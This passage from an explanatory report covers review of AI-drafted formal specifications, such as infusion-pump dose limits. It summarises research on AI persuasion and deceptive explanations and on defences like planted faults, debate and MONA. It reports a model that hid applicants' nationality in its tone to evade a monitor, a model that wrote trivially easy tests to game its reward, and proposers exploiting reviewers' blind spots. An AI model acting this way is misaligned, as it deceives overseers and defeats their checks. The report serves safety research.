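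In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the AI's suggested path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In 50-by-50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was highlighted, because they only had to look for a place where it crossed a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

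A good explanation lowers $c$, the effort of checking in the earlier calculation. A plain-language translation of a formula is much like the written directions, because the reader has to match each phrase to the symbols to find a mistake. The timeline of the pump's worst delivery, mentioned earlier, is more like the highlighted path.

But in the maze studies, the AI's path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so the explanation always exposed the mistake. A proposer's explanation may conceal the mistake even when it is very easy to read, as "capped at 10 ml an hour" does. Making an explanation easier to check therefore helps only if the mistake is visible in it.

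### Deliberately misleading explanations

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations that support a wrong answer. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdicts, and others also saw a reason for each, written by GPT-3, an older model.

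Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts given without an explanation did. Neither doing well on a test of reflective thinking nor trusting AI less reliably protected people.

The comparison with honest explanations needs some caution. In one of the published trivia examples, the statement that an aircraft's black box is black is marked as true and the explanation that it is bright orange is marked as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. Mistakes like this would make deception look more persuasive than it is, although they wouldn't affect the results for headlines.

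Danry and colleagues also found that people considered deceptive explanations less credible when the reason didn't logically support the verdict. They recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would help with some explanations of specifications, but a valid argument can still mislead if it contains an ambiguous word. "The counter resets every hour and the pump stops at 10 ml, so no patient gets more than 10 ml an hour" is valid if "hour" means a clock hour throughout. The nurse is misled only if she takes the last "hour" to mean any 60 minutes.

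### How persuasive AI systems are

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from studies of political opinions and charitable donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

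| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI systems therefore moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters included four world champions, who had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Even after extra coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

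The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of claims a fact-checker could verify from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders and versions of the AI, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation across only 13 conditions, but the result of limiting the AI is consistent with it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their earlier 2025 study in *Science* also found that the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion.

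Accuracy mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, as the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or invented things. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A proposer that wrote a long explanation full of claims could therefore be persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and a reviewer who felt well informed afterwards could easily be mistaken.

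In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6%. But in the lottery study described earlier, advice from an AI didn't change how much of a possible £97 people would donate. The smaller amount at stake in the fundraising experiment may explain part of the difference.

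### From public opinion to technical review

A technical reviewer may be harder to persuade than these participants. A test can rarely settle a political opinion, but an engineer can simulate a pump, consult a colleague or take a week to think. Reviewers also have more reason to be careful, because a mistake could injure someone. The researchers instructed their models to persuade, which a hospital wouldn't do. Knowledge also seems to help. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is small, though, so expertise may offer less protection than reviewers expect.

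On the other hand, people usually have an opinion about a political issue before the conversation starts, and have probably heard arguments on both sides. A clinician approving a sensor tolerance may have no prior opinion and may not have heard any of the arguments. The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the participants, whereas a proposer that has worked with the same reviewer for months could predict which arguments she will accept and which details she won't question.

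When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading would matter less for a specification than for a political campaign, which needs people to keep an opinion until election day. A specification takes effect as soon as the reviewer approves it and stays in force even if she later stops believing the argument that persuaded her.

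## Designing reviews that detect faulty specifications

A reviewer can judge a draft specification by the behaviours it permits, rather than by its formula or the proposer's explanation. Software can work out these behaviours and show her particular examples, such as a timeline of doses, so that she can say whether each is acceptable. Reviewers can also write down what they need before they see the draft, run mechanical checks for common faults, or use other AI systems to look for problems. Organisations can measure how well these methods work by planting faults in drafts.

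### Judging behaviours instead of formulas

A *trace* is a record of one possible run of a system. A specification is too permissive if it accepts a trace that people wouldn't, which in the notation used earlier is a trace in $S$ but not in $R$. Software can establish that a trace is in $S$, and the reviewer is the best judge of whether it is in $R$. She compares the trace with her own needs, so she doesn't have to read the formula.

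People may also find single traces easier to judge than whole specifications. Siu and colleagues re-analysed older data in which people matched traces to formulas more accurately than participants in the newer study judged whole specifications. However, the earlier participants had more training in logic, and they still had trouble recognising violations.

The choice of traces shown to the reviewer matters. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used AI to translate 108 sections of Virginia's driving code into temporal logic. The sections averaged 273 words, and comparing them with the formulas was so slow that the researchers used traces instead. For each formula, software produced one of the shortest traces that violated it. Two researchers, with a third to settle disagreements, then judged whether the driving in that trace also broke the law. They were sure it did for 89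 of the 106 formulas they reviewed.

This check takes little effort, but it mainly finds formulas that are too strict. The clock-hour draft for the infusion pump would pass it. A trace that violates the draft might deliver 11 ml between 13:00 and 14:00, and a nurse would agree that this is an overdose. To find the fault, she has to see a harmful delivery that the draft *accepts*. Almost all the deliveries it accepts are harmless, so showing her a random selection could do more harm than good. In the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, drawing several winning paths seems to have convinced people that a faulty specification was safe.

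Traces can also hide a fault in the vocabulary. Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers several kinds of conduct, including speeding and following too closely. The AI's formula reduced all of them to one true-or-false label, "aggressive driving", that must never be true. A reviewer who sees a trace with this label set to true will agree that the driver broke the law, but she won't learn whether the system would ever apply the label to a car that follows too closely.

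### Cases on which two drafts disagree

A good way to choose traces is to look for cases that two plausible drafts treat differently. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate such cases, but an ordinary solver is enough for dose limits.

Divide the time from 13:00 to 15:00 into twelve ten-minute steps, and let $x_i\ge0$ be the volume delivered in step $i$. The clock-hour draft requires

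$$x_1+\dots+x_6\le10\quad\text{and}\quad x_7+\dots+x_{12}\le10$$

while the sliding-window limit that the clinicians wanted requires

$$x_j+\dots+x_{j+5}\le10\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,7$$

Ten-minute steps cover only windows that start on a ten-minute mark, and shorter steps would cover more. The solver looks for volumes that satisfy the clock-hour draft but violate the sliding-window limit, so at least one of the seven sums has to exceed 10. The sums for $j=1$ and $j=7$ can't, because they are the two clock hours that the draft limits. But the sum for $j=2$, which covers 13:10 to 14:10, can reach 20 if $x_6=x_7=10$ and every other volume is zero, which is the familiar overdose on either side of 14:00.

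The solver then searches in the other direction, for volumes that satisfy the sliding-window limit but violate the clock-hour draft. None exist, because both clock hours are among the seven windows. This proves that the clock-hour draft is more permissive, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the pump may deliver 10 ml just before 14:00 and another 10 ml just after.

A solver that looks for any disagreement could return an unhelpful one, such as $x_2=10$ and $x_7=0.1$, which exceeds the limit by only 0.1 ml. A busy nurse might not object to that. Asking for the largest volume that the draft permits in any 60 minutes is better. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that builds tools related to ARIA's programme, wants users to be able to question specifications with "non-learned tools". A solver is one such tool, and it contains no information about the reviewer, so it can't tailor its examples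 to what she is likely to overlook.

Formulas written for the same real request often disagree. Saha and colleagues had AI models write four formulas for each request. All four meant the same thing for 87% of short robot instructions, but for only 25% of the sections of the driving code. Their system shows the traces on which the formulas disagree to AI judges, and has the models revise their formulas until they converge.

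The judges can't settle every disagreement, because some requests don't contain the answer. For example, a request for a robot to go first to A and then to B doesn't specify whether it may pass through B on the way to A. On one benchmark, the system's formulas matched the reference answers for 75.8% of requests, and for 100% once the researchers removed requests whose timing could be read in two ways. Only the person who made the request can say which reading is right, so these are the cases a tool should bring to an approver.

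But if every draft uses clock hours, the solver will correctly report that the drafts are equivalent, and the reviewer will never see the question. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because the models in their tests agreed on a correct formula much more often than on the same wrong one.

### Clarifying a request with test cases

A tool can also put these cases to people as questions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with a system called TiCoder. A language model writes several programs for a request, along with some tests, and TiCoder asks the user whether a particular test should pass. To choose the test, it counts how many programs pass ($a$) and how many fail ($b$), and calculates

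$$\frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)}$$

A test that two of five programs pass scores 2/3, while one that all five pass scores 0. The higher the score, the more programs TiCoder can discard whichever way the user answers.

Fifteen programmers each did three short tasks, using a different method for each. They had to find the one correct program among five, or say that none was correct.

| Method | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
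|---|---|---|---|
| Review all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First say whether two tests should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First give the correct output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between 40% and 84%. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time could be due to chance. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen tests that exposed at least one faulty program. Correct answers also shortened the list of programs to review, which probably explains part of the gain.

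Seeing a proposed answer can affect whether people get a question right. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Seeing the answer helped because it was right, though Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught a wrong one.

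After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards the correct program, because it discards every program that contradicts the user. A specification review would be safer if it treated a surprising answer as a reason to ask again. A review may not need many questions, though. In simulations with users who never made mistakes, one question raised the share of tasks on which GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct from 67% to 82%, and four more questions added about two percentage points.

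Another approach is to write the tests from the request alone, before a draft exists. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) applies this to Alloy, a language for specifying structures such as who may enrol in which course. GPT-5 wrote equal numbers of examples that a correct specification should accept and reject, and the researchers ran them against thousands of faulty specifications written by people, mostly students.

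With one example of each kind, 38% of the faulty specifications passed. With five of each kind, 6.4% did. If each pair of examples had independently missed 38%, five pairs would have missed less than 1%, so the faults that got past one pair tended to get past the others. For instance, one requirement said that only students can be enrolled in courses. The most common faulty version banned professors from enrolling, and it passed a pair of GPT-5's tests because neither test included a professor who was also a student.

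The 6.4% is also somewhat optimistic, because Cunha and Macedo counted only requirements for which all of GPT-5's examples were valid. In three runs with three examples of each kind, 14 examples contradicted the reference answer, and 13 of these were meant to be rejected. Reviewers need examples meant to be rejected to detect permissive drafts, so people who know the domain should check those examples before anyone relies on them.

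### Mechanical checks for vacuity and weakness

Some faults are detectable without knowing what people want. A solver can find vacuous rules by checking whether each rule's precondition ever holds in the world model. For the lift described earlier, it would flag the rule because the sensor can never show an overload. A person still has to decide what to do, because a rule can be vacuous for a good reason, such as a design that makes the dangerous situation impossible.

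Engineers can use *mutation* to find a weak specification. They slightly change a correct system so that it misbehaves, then check whether the specification rejects the altered version, called a mutant. Suppose a correct pump controller keeps a running total for the last 60 minutes and stops at 10 ml. One mutant stops at 11 ml instead, and the clock-hour draft rejects it. Another resets its total on the hour, and the draft accepts it, so the reviewer learns that the draft doesn't require the total to cover the last 60 minutes.

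*MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) automatically applies 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs and checks whether each changed program, or mutant, still verifies. If it does, the specification may be too weak, or the change may not matter. Amaral and Mendes ran the tool on 794 real-world programs and examined a subset of the mutants that still verified by hand. They found five weak specifications, an average of one for every 241 lines of code.

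The method can detect a weakness only if some mutant exposes it. Typical changes are very small, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and might never produce a controller that resets on the hour. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) therefore describes a second stage in which a language model writes subtler bugs, such as boundary errors. *SpecSyn* uses mutants both to assess drafts and to strengthen them.

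Researchers can also alter the output instead of the program. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model suggests plausible wrong outputs, and a specification's score is the share it rejects. This works when each input has one correct output. When several outputs are valid, the altered output may also be correct, so a check of this kind can wrongly fail a good specification, according to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026). It can also miss real faults. In a task to filter the odd numbers in a list, one mutation-based check accepted a specification that didn't require the list's order to be preserved, whereas ordinary test cases exposed the fault.

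Mutation also depends on starting from a correct program. Wang and colleagues found many specifications that had copied a program's mistakes. Such a specification would reject most mutants of the faulty program and get a high score. For example, if the pump's controller itself resets on the hour, the clock-hour draft could get an excellent score. The score measures how closely a specification describes the program, so reviewers need other evidence that the program does what people need.

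### Requirements and judgements before the draft

Reviewers can avoid overlooking a missing requirement by listing what they need before they see the proposal. A nurse might write that the pump must deliver at most 10 ml in any 60 minutes and sound an alarm if the line is blocked. She can then check whether the draft covers each item, and decide whether to keep anything she hadn't thought of.

The approver should write sentences and examples rather than formulas. Greenman and colleagues point out in *Little Tricky Logic* that a tool will apply a property as written, even if the person who wrote it misunderstands it.

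People forget requirements too, particularly those about what happens around the machine. *Hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, can help. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite a team that applied one form of hazard analysis to two AI systems, one for monitoring prescription drugs and one for face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognised. For the pump, a wider boundary would include the nurses who restart it, which might lead someone to ask whether a restart clears the running total.

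An interface can also make reviewers commit to a judgement before it shows them the AI's, which designers call a *cognitive forcing function*. The version of TiCoder that asked for an output was a mild example, and it exposed a misunderstanding that a proposed answer would have hidden. People found this version less demanding than reviewing all five programs without questions, and it took them no longer.

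More demanding versions could take more time, as drawing paths did in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues. Reviewers may also dislike waiting for help, since the developers at WirelessCar generally preferred to get an AI review at the start. An organisation could save time by using forced judgements only where a mistake would be serious.

A first judgement doesn't help much if the reviewer drops it as soon as the AI gives a different answer, as people often did in the study of happy and sad faces. The review tool should store the original answer and prompt the reviewer for a reason if they change it. If the reason isn't convincing, a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer could review the case.

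### Independent proposers, critics and debate

A second AI system can write its own specification for the same request, so that a solver can compare the two drafts. How much this helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most $1/n$, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$. If each draft is faulty with probability $p$ and the faults have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are faulty is

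$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose each system uses clock hours by mistake in 20% of its drafts. If the mistakes are independent, both drafts are faulty 4% of the time, and comparing them exposes 80% of the first system's faulty drafts. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both drafts are faulty 12% of the time, and the comparison exposes only 40% of the first system's faulty drafts.

Even systems from different companies can make correlated mistakes, because they learn from overlapping text and pick up human misreadings from it. One of Cunha and Macedo's requirements was that a professor can't teach colleagues, where "colleagues" meant other teachers of the same course. Many students took the word to mean any other professor, and GPT-5 made the same mistake in all three runs. A second model, or even a human reviewer, could easily have agreed with GPT-5's reading.

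A shared input can have the same effect. Saha and colleagues generated four formulas for each law by running two models at two levels of randomness each. All four formulas used the same list of 352 basic statements about driving, written by a third model. If the list lacked a term for following too closely, none of the formulas could express it. Using different information may therefore do more to make drafts independent than using a different model. For example, one proposer could work from the clinicians' request and another from reports of past accidents with pumps.

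Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They favour combining diverse components with several layers of defence, so that safety depends less on any single AI component. But they note that tolerating faults this way requires well-defined safety requirements, because errors can't be detected without them. A backup controller won't make up for a requirement missing from every layer.

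An AI critic looks for faults in a draft instead of writing a rival one. To limit the critic's influence over the reviewer, the organisation could require it to submit a trace with each objection. A solver confirms that the draft and the world model permit the trace, and the reviewer decides whether it is acceptable. The critic's rhetoric then matters much less, which helps because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. If the objection is a false alarm, the reviewer only has to look at one example to dismiss it.

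A critic that finds nothing provides weaker evidence. If half of all drafts are adequate and the critic finds a fault in half of the faulty ones, a review that finds nothing raises the chance that a draft is adequate from 50% to 67%. The increase is smaller if the critic tends to miss the same faults as the reviewer. Separate instructions don't make a critic independent. In the experiments by Saha and colleagues, the model that judged the traces had also written half of the formulas.

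In *debate*, one AI system argues for a proposal, another argues against it, and a person decides who is right. The theory of persuasion described earlier suggests that the opponent has a reason to reveal tests that the proposer would leave out. Suppose the opponent presents the case where the pump delivers 20 ml around 14:00. The defender might reply that the pump can't deliver that fast, which a solver can check against the world model and an engineer can check against the pump. Or it might argue that the dose is harmless, which a clinician can judge. Either way, the dispute narrows from a long document to one point that someone can check.

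Debate doesn't help if both systems overlook the same fault, and some faults don't show up in any single trace. A specification that allows harm with a probability of up to one in ten thousand may be too lenient, but no single trace can show this. The reviewer has to judge whether that probability is acceptable, and the two systems can then gain more from persuasive wording.

### Planting faults to measure detection

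An organisation can estimate its false approval rate by planting faults. Someone outside the review takes specifications that the organisation is confident are adequate, adds a known fault to each, and mixes them with ordinary drafts without telling the reviewers which are which. That person removes the altered specifications before the proof stage. They should also count how many adequate drafts the reviewers reject, since a team that rejected everything would have a false approval rate of zero.

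If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated detection rate is 60%. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the false approval rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If half of all drafts are adequate and reviewers accept 90% of those, the chance that an approved draft is adequate is between 60% and 80%. To estimate the detection rate to within five percentage points, the organisation would need about 370 planted faults.

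The detection rate for planted faults also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. If reviewers caught 60% of the planted faults and found six real ones over the same period, there were about ten real faults in total, and about four are still there. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

That may not be true, because people plant faults they can think of, and other people are likely to think of them too. Someone who has to spoil a dose limit might change 10 ml to 100 ml, or delete the alarm. But an AI that has learned from approvals will tend to leave the faults reviewers missed.

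Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious faults and 30% of subtle ones. If the planted faults are split equally between the two kinds, reviewers catch 60% of them. But if a proposer starts with the same mixture and drops whatever the reviewers catch, 10% of its obvious faults and 70% of its subtle ones survive the first round. Seven out of eight surviving faults are then subtle, and reviewers would catch only 37.5% of a new batch with this mixture. With further rounds, the rate approaches 30%. At that rate, the six real faults reviewers found would imply a total of 20, with 14 still undetected instead of the four implied by the 60% rate.

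Organisers can make the test more realistic by planting faults that got past earlier reviewers, such as the 60 incomplete specifications from VeriContest. They could also ask a capable model to write faults that these reviewers will miss. This would be closer to what an optimising proposer does, but it would create a record of which faults get through. That record would have to be kept out of the proposer's training data.

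## Reducing the proposer's ability and incentive to influence approval

Keeping records of missed faults out of a proposer's training data is one way to change the AI system instead of the review. Developers can also reduce the proposer's ability to influence approvers by limiting what it knows about them or can show them, and reduce its incentive by changing how training rewards approved drafts. Incentive probably matters more in the long run, because a system rewarded for approval will tend to learn about its approvers even if it starts out knowing nothing about them.

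### A prover that knows only mathematics

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent for the proof stage that would know very little about people. It would interact only with a formal theorem prover, add proved facts to a library, and train only on mathematics and computer science. As explained earlier, a prover loses little from these restrictions.

Their plan would also use general language models to translate informal mathematics into formal statements. The translator and the prover would train together. A translation becomes training data for the translator if the prover proves the statement and the statement helps to prove other results, as its informal original did. Human approval enters this loop only through some translations that people have verified, so training gives the translator little incentive to impress people.

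This is promising for theorems, because a mistranslated theorem will often be false or useless. But for a dose limit, the prover can't check whether clinicians wanted clock hours, and the clock-hour formula is easier to prove things about, so the loop could even favour it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that a general AI without goals could generate training data for a narrow AI in a carefully chosen domain, leaving out skills such as persuasion and hacking. A system that drafts dose limits could learn what it needs to know about pumps, drugs and timing this way, but it would probably misread nurses more often because it would know less about how they talk. The paper also notes that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, so a drafter might collude with a persuasive explainer it works with.

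None of this helps once a frontier model drafts the specifications, because its pretraining has already covered persuasion. Developers could still use a restricted prover alongside it. But if they keep whichever drafter gets the most approvals, this outer-loop selection will adapt even a narrow drafter to its reviewers.

### Forms instead of free text

Limiting a proposer's output reduces its influence whatever the proposer knows. Suppose it can only fill in a form for a dose limit, with 100 possible volumes, 24 lengths of time, fixed or sliding periods, and an optional alarm requirement. That allows 9,600 proposals, or about 13 bits of information. If the proposer could also write a 200-word explanation, and every fourth word could be swapped for an equally natural one, it could choose among $2^{50}$ versions of the explanation, over a quadrillion, and would have far more chances to find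 wording that a particular approver likes.

The form also shows the nurse the choice between fixed and sliding periods, but only because somebody thought of that choice when designing the form. If nobody thought about whether restarting the pump clears its running total, the form has no field for it, and the proposer can't raise the issue. Software could also replace the names in a formula with neutral ones, so that nobody is reassured by a variable called "safe dose", but this would remove helpful names too.

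Nobody appears to have tested such formats on approvers. Their main advantage over restricted training is that they would work with a frontier model. But some of the 9,600 proposals are faulty, and developers who keep the system with the highest approval rate will still select for faults that reviewers miss.

### A separate explainer

Another way to limit the proposer is to have a different system explain the draft, using only the formal text and the world model, so that the proposer can't argue for its draft. However, the explainer can't explain why the draft uses clock hours, which an approver may have good reason to ask.

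The proposer could still influence the explainer through the formal text. No study seems to have tested this directly, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report a closely related experiment in *MONA*. They trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In their artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

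With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The model described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it warned that she had very little disposable income.

In a variation, the writer's reward depended on the decisions of a *frozen* model, which no longer learned. The writer again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. A separate explainer could similarly pass on a proposer's influence without having learned to cooperate with it.

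A formula has less room for tone than a summary, although the proposer still chooses its definitions and the order of its clauses. The writer in the experiment also had a reason to develop a code, because it earned rewards for what the reader did. Separation should therefore work better if the proposer's reward doesn't depend on the explainer or the approver. Frontier models can fill both roles, but two copies of one model may share the same misreadings. If developers choose the explainer that approvers like best, they may also get a persuasive one.

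### Removing the reward for approval

A causal diagram can show where a proposer's incentive comes from. Each arrow means that one thing affects the next:

$$\text{proposal}\to\text{approver's belief}\to\text{approval}\to\text{reward}$$

An AI system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves similarly that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome. In the diagram, the path runs through the approver's belief, so training can reinforce anything that makes her belief more favourable, whether it informs or misleads her.

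The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding the proposer for approval. Developers could instead reward it when its draft correctly classifies hidden examples of safe and dangerous deliveries that clinicians wrote beforehand. A reassuring explanation would then not increase the reward. But writing the examples takes experts' time, and requirements the examples don't cover have no effect on training.

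Rewarding true answers doesn't guarantee honest ones either, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains. It defines an honest answer as one that reports what the system itself considers most likely. Suppose developers ask the proposer whether a formula protects patients and reward it for matching an answer key written by experts. If the experts overlooked the clock-hour fault, the proposer gets a higher reward for predicting their mistake than for reporting the fault.

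Removing the reward also doesn't stop developers from selecting for approval afterwards. Suppose they train 20 proposers without it, and their drafts' false approval rates vary by chance around 20%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the proposers are otherwise equally good and the developers keep the one whose drafts pass most often, its expected false approval rate is about 29%. Choosing by performance on hidden examples would avoid this if the developers don't reuse the examples so often that they select for success on those particular examples too.

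### Fixing the reward before the approver reacts

Developers can use some of the information in approvals without rewarding the proposer for the approver's reaction to each new draft. They could train a model of her preferences on her past decisions, freeze it, and use it to reward the proposer. The proposer then gains nothing by changing what she wants, because the frozen model stays the same.

However, a frozen model may copy her blind spots. If she has approved clock-hour limits before, it will probably reward them, and the proposer can search for its other mistakes. The loan experiment shows that a writer can learn to influence a frozen reader. Freezing the model therefore protects her preferences from manipulation more than it protects her from drafts that exploit her existing habits. Freezing also makes the proposer less useful when hospital practice changes. Developers may undo much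 of the benefit if they choose among frozen models by how many approvals each one leads to.

Another option is *decoupled approval*, in which the approver rates a different draft from the one the proposer submits. The submitted draft then can't improve its own rating, for example by tampering with the software that records votes. But the approver still reads the draft they rate, so the proposer still benefits from writing persuasively.

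### Ignoring effects that pass through belief

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a general method that includes frozen preference models and decoupled approval as special cases. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs might be. Their method trains an AI system as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part.

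For a proposer, the delicate part is the approver's belief. Let $r(a,z)$ be the reward for draft $a$ when she holds belief $z$, and let $Z_a$ be the belief that draft $a$ causes. Ordinary training maximises $r(a,Z_a)$, whereas a *path-specific objective* maximises

$$r(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

where $\bar a$ is a default draft, such as one with a standard explanation. Suppose the reward is ten points for approval plus one point for each of ten hidden examples that the draft gets right, and the approver's belief after the default draft gives a 50% chance of approval.

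| Draft | Chance of approval with its own explanation | Examples right | Ordinary expected reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, plain explanation | 60% | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Clock hour, reassuring explanation | 90% | 8 | 17 | 13 |

The path-specific objective favours the correct draft, whereas ordinary training favours the faulty one. But under the path-specific objective, approval adds five points to every draft, so the approver's verdict has no effect on training. When she rejects the clock-hour draft for a good reason, the proposer learns nothing from it, because good and bad reasons both affect her verdict through her belief, and the objective ignores effects that pass through her belief.

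Developers could hide the proposer's explanation from approvers and have them judge example deliveries that a solver picks. The formula could then affect the reward through those deliveries, but the explanation couldn't. The proposer could still benefit from faults in the formula that those deliveries don't reveal.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the loss of usefulness with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long one is worth 1, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent trained as if the person's position were fixed takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short route, so it still responds to events it didn't cause.

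They also tested the method on simulated content recommenders, whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The training process regularly replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. When the researchers calculated the scores for this selection as if recommendations didn't change users' preferences, those preferences drifted less, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Developers who choose between proposers could similarly compare them with the approver's belief held constant. Comparing actual approval rates instead would again reward proposers for changing that belief in ways that make approval more likely.

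Preferences still drifted in the experiment, even when recommendations were completely random. The method removes the incentive to change the delicate part but doesn't prevent side effects, so it is safe only if accidental influence does little harm. That condition doesn't hold very well when an approver can't read the formula, since an unintended ambiguity is enough to mislead her about it. Developers also have to draw the causal diagram correctly and observe or simulate the approver's beliefs, which can be hard.

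### Rewarding each step separately

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) addresses plans in which an AI system does something now to earn a reward later. For example, a proposer that also writes the proof might draft a loose specification because this makes the proof easier. If $r_1$ is the reward for the draft and $r_2$ the reward for the proof, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the drafting step to maximise $r_1+r_2$. MONA trains it to maximise only $r_1$, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the draft will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing how the later steps turn out.

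Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a task close to writing specifications. A model turned a programming problem into ten test cases, then wrote a program and was rewarded for how many of those tests it passed. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. This rating also counted toward the reward, with a tenth of the weight. If the tests were rated perfectly, the model would earn about 0.6 for passing half of a thorough set and about 1.1 for passing all of an easy set. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing step was 0.1 in both cases, so making the tests easy did not increase it.

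With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, often with the same answer for every case. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. With the same ratings, models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. In the main loan experiment, MONA also prevented the hidden use of nationality, and the model's decisions were about as good as the permitted information allowed.

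These were small two-step experiments designed to make the problem visible. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways. Still, the task shows that an AI system can learn to weaken the standard people later use to judge it, and that a change to its training can prevent this.

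Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but not its incentive to control the current approval. They note that the agent could still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action before the rating can make such behaviour more likely. A hospital that used MONA should therefore have its overseers rate drafts without seeing the proposer's explanation.

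MONA's drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where the risks are still limited. The drawback seems smaller for specifications, because an approver shouldn't accept a draft whose value she can't see. The prover can still use surprising strategies, since a checker judges the result.

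Developers can undo some of the benefit if they train several proposers with MONA and keep the one whose drafts lead to the most successful proofs, because this again favours loose specifications. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in the variation with a frozen decision-maker, hidden use of nationality returned when approval depended on outcomes.

### A predictor without goals

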